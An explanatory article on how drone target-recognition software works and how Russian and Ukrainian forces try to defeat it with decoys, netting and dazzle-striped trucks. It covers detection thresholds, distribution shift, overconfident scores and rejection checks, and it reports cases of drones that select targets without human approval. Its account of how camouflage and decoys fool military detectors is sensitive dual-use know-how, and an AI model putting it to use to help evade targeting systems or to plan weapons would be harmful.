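# Decoys and camouflage against drone target recognition, and the retraining they force

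## How a drone's software recognises a target

Target recognition software finds vehicles, aircraft and people in a drone's video. Some of it runs on a small computer aboard the drone, and some on servers that receive video from many drones at once. Russia and Ukraine both use such software in their war, and both try to defeat it with camouflage and decoys. Camouflage is any change to a real target's appearance meant to stop recognition. Decoys are objects without military value built to pass for targets. Developers respond by retraining the software on pictures of the new camouflage and decoys.

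### From a frame to a decision

A drone's camera records perhaps 25 or 30 still pictures, called frames, each second. Each frame is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. If the grid is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 200 metres of ground, an eight-metre military truck seen from above is about 77 pixels long. With a kilometre of ground in view, the truck is only about 15 pixels long, and its cab, wheels and cargo bed blur together.

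Each frame goes to the detector, a trained model that marks objects in an image with a box, a class from a fixed list ("truck", "tank", "person") and a confidence score from 0 to 1. For this frame, the detector might give the truck 0.83, a hay trailer beside a barn 0.41, and a patch of shadow 0.12. A score of 0.83 does not necessarily mean there is an 83% chance that the box holds a truck. The model calculates the score, and only a comparison with known answers shows how often boxes that score 0.83 are right.

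The software then discards every detection whose score falls below a set value, the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the truck and removes the trailer and the shadow. The software passes the remaining detections to a tracker, a program that links boxes from one frame to the next, usually by pairing boxes that overlap or that lie where the object's motion would carry it. If a tree hides the truck for half a second, the tracker can keep estimating the truck's position and link it to the new box when it reappears. The tracker can also drop a box that appears in only one frame.

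The operator sees the video with coloured boxes drawn over it. The blog OSINTukraine (2025) relayed an analysis by the German newspaper *Bild* of strike videos from a corps of Ukraine's National Guard. In those videos, green boxes mark potential targets and purple ones mark targets that the software has already recognised. A target turns red once the operator has approved the attack with the cursor. When deciding whether to approve, the operator can use information that is not in the video, such as which roads civilians use or what a reconnaissance unit reported an hour earlier.

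### Learning from examples, and two ways of being wrong

A drone's detector learns what a truck looks like from labelled images, not from rules written by developers. In each image, people have drawn a box around every object and entered its class. Developers run the detector on an image, compare its boxes with the human ones, and compute a single number for the size of the error. They then slightly adjust the model's parameters, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error, and repeat this over a very large number of images. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the algorithm learns for itself to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients (changes in brightness from one pixel to the next) with the labels. The detector then applies whatever combination of these worked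 on the training images to the truck on the road.

De Cubber also pointed out that developers do not want a detector trained on military buses to classify school buses as military. This is difficult because a military bus and a school bus of the same make can have the same outline.

A detector can fail to report a real target, which is a missed detection, or report a target where there is none, which is a false alarm. Reporting a decoy or a civilian vehicle as a target counts as a false alarm, even if the detector identified its shape correctly. Suppose 100 military trucks pass under the cameras in a day. The detector reports 70 of them and misses 30. It also reports 20 other objects as targets, including farm lorries, wrecks and decoys. Precision, the share of reported targets that are real, is therefore 70 out of 90, or 78%.

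Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a stricter setting, the same detector might report only 50 of the trucks, along with 5 false alarms. Precision would rise to 91%, but the detector would miss half the trucks. As long as some real trucks score lower than some hay trailers, no threshold can eliminate both errors. Which error is worse depends on how the reports are used. An analyst who checks a false alarm loses a few seconds, but a drone that attacks one may kill people.

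### Flagging, lock-on and search

News reports tend to put three quite different arrangements under the name "AI drone".

In flagging, software marks objects in video and a person then looks at them. Ukraine's Avengers system works this way. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Avengers supplies target detection to Vezha, the video module of DELTA, which Ukrainian forces use to collect and share battlefield information. Flagging mainly saves time. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *What is the kill chain* that it saves up to 90% of the hours analysts spend searching imagery for signs of the enemy.

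In lock-on, a person picks an object and software steers the drone into it. The object's class hardly matters any more, but the tracker has to follow the same patch of image as it grows, turns and changes shape. Armies want this because the radio link often fails in the last seconds, and jamming is not the only cause. The Hornet, a US-made attack drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can swing the antenna away from the satellite. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this problem to Business Insider, and UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relayed his remarks.

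Lock-on can also fail. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It also reports that a Ukrainian developer complained in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Progress since then has been quick. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes trials held in September 2026 in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A pass required two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven manufacturers passed. The results are good evidence that the drones can hold and hit a moving vehicle, but not that they can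 tell a military truck from a bus, since the published scenario had one kind of target and no decoys.

In search, the operator supplies an area and a list of classes, and the software attacks something that matches. This fits the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. In the best documented case, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that Russian operators had programmed the destination but that onboard software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators could establish this because the drones had no antennas and carried an unencrypted Nvidia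 minicomputer, whose code listed the kinds of object the detector was trained to find. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (Hindustan Times) points out that a lock-on drone and a search drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in software and in whether a person made the final choice. Strike footage alone will therefore rarely show which kind of drone was used.

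The record on search is thinner for Ukraine. Kramer reports that Ukraine, too, has tested self-targeting systems. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones searched for and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 with their communications cut. Kyiv has not confirmed it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists search among the most common scenarios for models trained on its data, in which a drone enters a designated area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not say there whether that logic includes a person's approval, but its *Smart weapons* states that a human operator makes the final decision on every target. Loose terminology adds to the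 confusion, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably.

### The Hornet

Accounts conflict most on the Hornet, a polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, was founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. It also cites a Janes reference work that describes the drone as capable of "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets".

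Okunev (2026) spent several days with a Hornet crew for *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. Once a military vehicle comes into view, the operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over it, and the drone locks on and flies itself to impact. But in the same article, the unit's deputy commander for drones says that detection, terminal guidance and impact run in "fully automated modes". A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

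Ukraine's defence ministry's general description of its mid-range drones, which include the Hornet, sounds closer to search. As summarised in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), an operator flies the drone to a target area, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting. Konyk (2026), in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, adds that the drone locks on automatically when it identifies the designated equipment. Neither summary mentions a step at which a person approves.

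Russian accounts also vary, even from the same man. *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026), published by the state outlet Vesti, reported that the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said in July that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to program code, so the drone might hit a bus full of children. By October, Kuzyakin was dismissing the Hornet's "smart AI" as a myth and describing preset algorithms for navigation and recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a preset algorithm can pick a target, but neither rests on published evidence about the code.

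Much of the conflict between these accounts may be a matter of wording. A drone that flags a truck, waits for a click and then flies itself into the truck does detect, track and engage autonomously, even though a person chose the target. Okunev's description fits this reading, and it is the only account from a reporter who watched a crew at work. But it covers only one crew and cannot rule out a mode that needs no click. The manufacturer does not disclose even general specifications, so Militarnyi's *American Hornet* relies on media reports and Russian analyses of debris.

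If a drone searches for targets and attacks them without an operator's confirmation, camouflage has to fool only the detector. If an operator confirms each target, the camouflage has to fool the operator too, unless it keeps the detector from flagging a truck and the operator never looks closely at that stretch of road.

### The Avengers figures

The most widely quoted performance figure is for flagging. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that Avengers processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. Elsewhere the ministry makes a narrower claim, that the system detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in Vezha's video, and adds that it takes 2.2 seconds to detect one item. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* traces both the 70% and the 2.2 seconds to a ministry report of 2025. The 70% is therefore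 probably not a fresh measurement, and it may predate much of the disguise that Russian forces have since adopted.

Even if the figure is accurate, it reflects only missed targets, not false alarms. It is the equivalent of the 70 trucks found out of 100 in the example above, and the ministry has published no equivalent of the 20 false alarms. A detector that found 70 trucks and raised 700 false alarms would also score 70%. If Avengers raised one false alarm per stream, people would have more than 3,000 to dismiss each day.

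The 70% also covers only the targets that were counted. It leaves out a truck in a barn that no camera filmed, and presumably a truck under a net so good that the people who checked the video missed it, because someone has to know that a target is there before scoring it as missed. The ministry also doesn't break the figure down by disguise. If 10 of 100 trucks are disguised, and the detector finds 70 of the 90 plain ones and none of the disguised ones, its detection rate is 70%. If the enemy then disguises 50 of the 100, the same detector finds about 39.

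### What the other side can change

An opponent normally has no access to the detector, its threshold or its training images, but does control much of what the camera films. One option is to change how real targets look. Russian crews, for instance, have painted trucks in black and white stripes, hoping that the detector's score will fall below the threshold and it will miss the truck.

Decoys increase the number of false targets. Suppose a detector finds 70 of 100 real trucks and raises 20 false alarms, so that 78% of its detections are real trucks. If 100 dummy trucks are added and the detector responds to them as readily as to real ones, it still finds the 70 real trucks, but false alarms rise to 90 and precision falls to 44%. Camouflage and decoys also reinforce each other, because an operator who lowers the detection threshold to recover painted trucks will let in more of the dummies.

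## Why an unfamiliar appearance leads to a wrong answer

Before developers release a detector, they usually test it on held-out images, which are labelled pictures they did not use in training. These normally come from the same flights, weeks and stretches of road as the training images, so a good score only shows that the detector works on similar images. A detector that finds 90% of the trucks in them may find far fewer once the other side has repainted its trucks. The score shows even less if developers split video frames at random between training and testing, because neighbouring frames hardly differ and many test images will nearly duplicate a training image.

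Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training images and the images it receives in use. An image unlike anything in the training set is out of distribution. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas described Russia's striped trucks, which no longer resemble the software's training images, as out of distribution.

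### What can change

Stripes change a truck's appearance, so a detector that associates military trucks with large patches of dull green receives sharp black and white edges instead. The background can also change while the truck stays the same, such as when snow falls or the driver leaves the road and parks in a farmyard.

A change of viewing angle can affect recognition as much as a coat of paint. From the side, a truck shows its wheels, cab door and cargo bed, but from directly above it looks like little more than a rectangle. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a literature survey, reports that one well-known detector lost 50% of its performance, and another 30%, when researchers moved them from ground-level photographs to aerial ones. Some of that loss occurs because a person seen from high up may cover only a few pixels.

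The mix of vehicles can also change, even if each vehicle looks as familiar as before. Suppose a detector recognizes 70% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for them. On a road that carries 100 military trucks and 1,000 lorries a day, it reports 70 trucks and 20 lorries as military, so its precision is 78%. On a road with 10 military trucks and as many lorries as before, it reports 7 trucks and 20 lorries, and its precision falls to 26%.

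In the field, several of these changes usually occur together. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) measured their combined effect. The researchers came from the Dutch research organisation TNO and several European institutes and defence companies. They tested eight families of publicly available detectors, most of them trained on everyday photographs, on 3,316 video frames recorded in France and Norway. The frames showed people and vehicles, including tanks and howitzers. They are not public, so no developer could have trained on them.

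The detectors only had to label each object "person" or "vehicle", but the best one reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 29. This score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed detections and false alarms across all classes. Under a stricter rule for how closely a detector's boxes must fit the objects, no detector reached 10 on small objects filmed from the air.

A low score can mean that the images are hard rather than unfamiliar. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), RT-DETR, the model family that did best on the military frames, scored 70 on everyday photographs but only 33 on street scenes, even though it had been trained on each kind of image. Some errors on the military frames also hardly matter in practice. For example, a few boxes counted as poor fits because they left out a tank's gun barrel.

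Better evidence of a shift came when Liezenga and colleagues trained the detectors further on civilian pictures taken by drones over Chinese cities. The score of one version of RT-DETR rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on the aerial frames, although the new pictures contained no tanks, and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on the ground-level frames. The viewing angle probably explains much of both changes, but the landscape may have contributed, because the aerial frames all came from France and the ground-level ones all came from Norway, where there was snow.

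Figures from systems in use are consistent with this but less detailed. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on the US military's Maven targeting system. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Fog both makes a truck look unfamiliar and hides it, and the Maven figures do not separate the two effects.

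### Recognising a vehicle without the vehicle

Training rewards any cue that reduces the detector's error. If every tank in the training images stands on mud and every truck on asphalt, the mud helps to identify a tank as well as its tracks do. A shortcut is a cue, like the mud, that predicts the object's class in the training images but does not define it. Held-out images from the same collection contain the same mud, so testing on them does not reveal that the detector relies on it.

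In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested how much of a high score can come from such cues. The experiments used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes collected as the instrument moves. Each picture showed one vehicle, and the network only had to name its type. Shaya blacked out either a square covering the vehicle or everything outside that square, and trained a separate network on each kind of picture.

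MSTAR, the older of two public datasets, has ten types of military vehicle. The newer, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle recorded in five kinds of scene. The table gives the share of vehicles that the networks identified correctly.

| Test | Full picture | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
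| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, a network scored 73.3% using only a 16-pixel-wide frame around the blacked-out square. Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test pictures share the same ground. ATRNet-STAR was designed to avoid this weakness, but a network still scored 63.3% from the background alone. Shaya also checked whether the position of the black square gave the answer away. A network that received only the position scored 5.2%, so nearly all of the information came from the ground.

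These figures show that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network trained on full pictures uses it, because the background-only network had no vehicles to learn from. Belloni and colleagues tested this more directly in an earlier experiment that Shaya cites. When they blacked out the background in pictures given to an already trained network, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, though probably partly because the black area was itself unfamiliar to the network.

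Shaya trained networks on pictures from sandstone and bare soil and tested them on pictures from a factory, a city and woodland. The accuracy of networks that received the full picture dropped from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. Networks that received only the vehicle reached 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background had been misleading the full-picture networks.

The background was not the main cause of the collapse, because even the vehicle-only networks fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. One reason may be that more than two thirds of what these networks received was still ground, since the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fitted in a box of 45 by 45. The vehicle's own radar echoes may also differ between scenes.

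Pretraining a network on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. The pretrained network matched the first network on full pictures from familiar scenes but scored 4 to 6 points higher on backgrounds alone. On new scenes, it scored only 16.8% with full pictures and 26.1% with the vehicle alone.

Shaya then varied the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down, while keeping the number of training pictures per vehicle type constant. Networks trained on a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, accuracy averaged 57%. It fell to 39% at a gap of 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

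Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help. Networks trained only on pictures taken at 30 degrees scored 71% on pictures taken at 45 degrees. When half of the training pictures came from 15 degrees instead, the score fell to 64%. Using many more pictures at every angle might change the result, but Shaya did not test this.

### From radar to cameras

The same mechanism applies to camera detectors, which also learn by using whatever cues reduce their error on labelled examples. Shaya's main network had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. The radar percentages do not apply to cameras, however, because radar shadows and bright reflections change with the viewing angle in ways that have no close equivalent in a photograph. Black and white paint that greatly changes how a truck looks on camera also makes little difference to radar.

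The tasks also differ. Shaya's networks always received a picture centred on or near one vehicle and had to choose a name for it. A drone's detector has to find the vehicle first, so it can fail by reporting nothing.

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) cut objects out of everyday photographs, pasted them onto other backgrounds and ran five detectors on the results. The detectors reported fewer objects but rarely gave the moved objects a wrong name. Missed detections rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell by 33% to 61%.

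Lowering the score threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. A detector produces many low-scoring candidate boxes before it applies the threshold, but many of the missed objects had no well-placed box at all. On the backgrounds that least suited the object, the share of objects with any well-placed box fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the boxes that did exist fell by only about 3%.

Pasting can leave visible edges, so the researchers also sorted unaltered photographs by how often each kind of object normally appears in each kind of scene. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least common fifth of pairings than in the middle fifth. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the most common fifth, which would be unexpected if familiar backgrounds simply helped detection. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns from familiar scenes, such as a car's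 usual position and size in the picture, and do worse when an object only partly fits them.

The researchers also altered objects within their original scenes. Moving an object to another spot had a mild effect, but rotating it raised missed detections by 94% on average, and shrinking it raised them by 106%. The effect of rotation is probably smaller for drones, because people photograph most everyday objects upright, while aerial training images show trucks pointing in every direction. The shrinking result is more relevant when a drone films from higher up than the drones that supplied its training images.

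### Confident and wrong

A wrong answer with a high confidence score is worse than a missed detection, which at least puts no wrong answer on the screen. The best-known military example comes from the US Air Force. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program. Its first data came from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It was then given data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

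The account comes from the official responsible for the area, but it gives only round figures and omits the program's name and the number of images used in the test. The Military Times article carried by Air Force Times dates the episode to 2021 and describes the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions". But Simpson had described a test with a changed sensor, angle and number of targets, so the figure does not measure how the program would have performed in combat.

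The way many models calculate confidence explains how this can happen. The model first computes a raw score for each class on its list. It then converts the raw scores f₁ to f_K into shares that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "truck", 1 for "tank" and 0 for "car", which gives a confidence of 0.94 in "truck". If the scores are instead −2, −5 and −6, the confidence is still 0.94, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. The evidence for every class is much weaker in the second case, but the confidence is the same, and there is no "none of these" class to choose instead.

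Some detectors add "background" as an extra class, and others score each class separately. Both designs give a low score when the evidence for every object class is weak, which is how stripes can push a truck's score below the threshold. But both have learned only from training images, and nothing in the calculation forces the score down when an image is unlike them.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for one common type of network, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves farther and farther from the training data in almost any direction. The units in these networks pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.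 As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. The lead of the highest raw score over the others then grows in proportion to the multiplier, which pushes the confidence toward 1.

Strictly, the theorem does not apply to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. The difference between a repainted truck and a green one is also finite. The experiments in the same work are closer to practice. A network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 0.95 on held-out photographs and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes.

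Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give low confidence on random noise. Its average confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs did not suffer. But its average confidence was almost unchanged, at 0.76, on photographs of unknown objects that resemble known ones.

### Software that declines to answer

The obvious response to overconfidence is to add a separate check that rejects a detection if the object looks unfamiliar. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) presents a recent version, PLUM, which works on a trained detector without further training.

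For each box, PLUM takes the detector's internal description of the contents, a list of 2,048 numbers called features, and scales the list to a standard length. It compares the list, z, with the average list μ for each known class by computing a squared distance:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ measures how much the features normally vary within a class and how they vary together. A difference in a normally stable feature therefore adds more to the distance than an equal difference in a feature that varies a lot. PLUM keeps the distance to the nearest class, even if the detector chose a different class.

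A raw distance is hard to interpret, partly because small boxes and boxes cut off by the edge of the image give different distances even for familiar objects. PLUM therefore adjusts for size and ranks each box against reference boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the image's edge. If only one of 999 reference boxes looks at least as unfamiliar as the new box, the new box's rank is (1 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.002. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe a rank of 0.002 and a real horse a rank of 0.92. With a cut-off of 0.05, the software would reject the giraffe and keep the horse.

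That cut-off should wrongly reject at most about 5% of familiar objects. The limit holds only if new pictures of familiar objects resemble the reference pictures, which they no longer do after a distribution shift.

Lee and colleagues tested PLUM with two detectors, one trained on everyday photographs and one on street scenes, and two collections of unknown objects. At a setting that kept 95% of the known objects, PLUM still let through 14% to 44% of the unknown ones. In the hardest of the four tests, where PLUM let through 44%, a check based on the detector's own confidence let through 72%. Part of this improvement may come from differences between the collections rather than between the objects, because in one test PLUM could often tell the two collections apart using only patches of background that contained no object.

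A rejection check also can't flag an object if the detector draws no box around it. Montoya and colleagues found that a standard detector trained on street scenes drew no box in 45% to 59% of the images meant to test it on unknown objects. The usual benchmark, which Lee and colleagues also used, leaves such images out of the score. Some of the images that were supposed to show only unknown objects also contained known classes, such as people.

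Montoya and colleagues removed those images and sorted the rest by how closely the unknown objects resembled the known ones. With the older rejection methods they tried, the software found and correctly flagged about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled known classes, such as zebras for a detector trained on horses. It flagged between 3% and 9% of the least similar objects, mostly because it did not detect them. The software found the similar objects more often, but it also mistook them for known classes more often.

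A rejection check can at best label a striped truck "unfamiliar", and only if the detector has drawn a box around it. An analyst can then look at the video and see a truck. A drone that searches without a radio link can't send the video to an analyst, so if it leaves every unfamiliar object alone, the paint protects the truck.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that checks for unfamiliar objects do not measure whether an object belongs to a known class. Some measure how uncertain the model is, and others, like PLUM, measure how far the object's features lie from those of the known classes. Either can lead to errors when a real truck has unusual features or when something that is not a truck has ordinary ones. The paper reports that larger models and more data do not remove these errors.

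A good decoy exploits the second kind of error. Its builders make it look like an ordinary truck, so its features lie close to the average for trucks and it ranks high. PLUM made the same mistake with a zebra that looked much like a horse. A stricter cut-off does not solve this, because one strict enough to reject the decoy also rejects every real truck that looks less typical.

Most dummies differ from real trucks in some visible detail, but a check can use that detail only if the detector's features preserve it. Lee and colleagues found that a detector's last layers, which serve only to separate the known classes, lose much of the information that distinguishes unknown objects, so PLUM reads an earlier layer. If a dummy and a truck produce the same pixels, no check of those pixels can tell them apart.

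## Paint, netting and other camouflage

Soldiers rarely know which detector the other side uses, so they design most camouflage without a particular one in mind. They hang nets over vehicles, tie on branches, weld on extra armour or change the paint. Any of these can lower a detector's confidence score, but nobody has calculated the effect in advance, whereas engineers do so when they compute a pattern against a specific detector.

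### How camouflage changes an image

Nets, branches and added armour hide parts of a vehicle. A detector that relies on a tank's turret, barrel and tracks has fewer features to recognise if a net covers the turret. Crews add armour to stop explosives, but it can also hide these features. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, mentions both Russian trucks that carried logs as makeshift armour and "turtle tanks", whose crews have built a metal shell over the hull and turret. The shell may make the tank look more like a shed from above.

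Other camouflage lowers the contrast between the vehicle and its background. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a dark green truck might measure 60 and the dry grass around it 140. A net that raises the truck to 130 reduces the difference in brightness at its edge from 80 to 10, which shadow, camera noise or video compression can easily hide. Multispectral covers are designed to match the background in several spectral bands, usually including infrared, so that a thermal camera also records less contrast.

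Bold patches of light and dark break up a vehicle's outline. They keep the contrast high, but the strongest edges run across the vehicle instead of around it. Newdick reports that Russian warships in Crimea were shaded for this purpose.

Camouflage can also add something that was not in the detector's training images, such as rows of tyres on an aircraft's wings. A person will still see an aircraft, but the detector may fail to recognise it.

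A leafy branch hides part of a truck, blurs its outline and matches the trees behind it. Zebra stripes break up the outline and add unfamiliar features, but they also make the truck stand out to people. They therefore make sense mainly where software is likely to process images of the truck before a person sees it.

### The striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with black and white stripes began to appear on social media. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, relays a 30 May report about one KAMAZ truck from Defense Express, a Ukrainian military news outlet. By 1 June, Newdick could show photographs of both KAMAZ and Ural heavy trucks. Some had fairly straight, zebra-like stripes, and others had a swirling, leaf-like pattern. The paint covered most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. It is unclear from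 the photographs whether the painters applied white over black or directly over the usual dark green.

By then, Ukraine had stepped up its attacks on Russian supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet. One Russian blogger said the stripes were an attempt to confuse the Hornet's guidance, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article.

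The paint resembles the "dazzle" camouflage that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Shapes painted on the hull made it harder for submarine crews to estimate a ship's speed and heading from cues such as the height of its masts and the angle of its bow. Defense Express objected that target recognition software does not depend on such measurements. This weakens the comparison with ships, but the stripes could still work, because they need only make a truck look different from the trucks in the training images.

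Todd Humphreys made this argument when he called the trucks out of distribution, and Geert De Cubber gave a similar explanation to RFE/RL. According to the same article, forest green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles would be obvious cues for a detector, and stripes can cover both. If the drone's training data contained no such patterns, De Cubber said, the stripes "would certainly have an effect" on the detector's performance. Humphreys was more guarded in July, when he said that a model shown a striped truck "may not realize what it is looking at" (quoted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine*, 2026). Both men were reasoning from how detectors learn, and neither reported a test on a striped truck.

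The effect should also depend on distance. Suppose the stripes are 30 centimetres wide and the frame is 1,920 pixels wide. If the frame covers 200 metres of ground, each stripe is about three pixels wide and the pattern is visible. If it covers a kilometre, each pixel spans about half a metre, so black and white blend into grey. The truck then appears small and grey, and it may still differ from the trucks in the detector's training images, but not because of its stripes. Many detectors shrink each frame before processing it, which makes the stripes blend at shorter distances.

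Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to work for only a short time. He told RFE/RL that developers would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles to retrain the detector, and that the Russians could then change the pattern. RFE/RL suggested that this might already be happening, because the swirling design had appeared after the first zebra stripes. It seems more likely that different crews were trying different patterns, because Newdick had photographs of both designs only two days after the Defense Express report.

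A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was adapting too, but would not discuss specifics. In July, a Brave1 spokesman went further and said Ukraine was adapting faster, according to an article from *The Economist* that Infobae published in Spanish. Brave1 has an obvious interest in saying so, and the article gives no figures.

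### Thermal cameras and human operators

Many of the doubts about the stripes concern thermal cameras, which record the heat objects give off instead of the light they reflect. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on a thermal sensor, and Defense Express made the same point. They are largely right, although black paint absorbs more sunlight than white, so the stripes can show up faintly in a thermal image on a sunny day.

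How much this matters depends on the drone. Some carry only an ordinary camera, and a thermal camera helps the software only if developers have trained a detector on thermal images. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in the Modern Ghana article that the outcome would depend on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the Russians use thermal camouflage along with the paint.

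Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* reports that Defense Express was also sceptical, arguing that the paint will have little effect, except perhaps a psychological one, once a Ukrainian operator has a striped truck in view. This is a strong objection when a person picks the target and the drone only has to lock on. The stripes may even help the drone then, because trackers generally follow a high-contrast patch more easily than a plain one. But the objection does not apply if the software fails to flag the truck and the operator therefore never notices it. Newdick, too, presumes that the painters want to avoid detection while a drone is still searching, not to shake it off in the final dive.

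Russian military bloggers were sceptical as well. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) quotes the channel Two Majors, which mocked the paint and said that three general-purpose AI services, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, had easily recognised both the truck and the camouflage.

That was not a test of a drone's detector. Services of this kind use very large models trained on huge collections of text and images, which probably include dazzle-painted ships and zebras. They run in data centres and can take several seconds over one photograph. A small drone's computer has to process many frames a second with a much smaller model, and the truck may be only a few dozen pixels long. But the result suggests that the picture still contains enough information to identify the truck, so a better-trained detector could in principle use it.

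Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the stripes would not prevent strikes "in any way", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures either, and he would have little reason to let Russian crews know if their paint was working.

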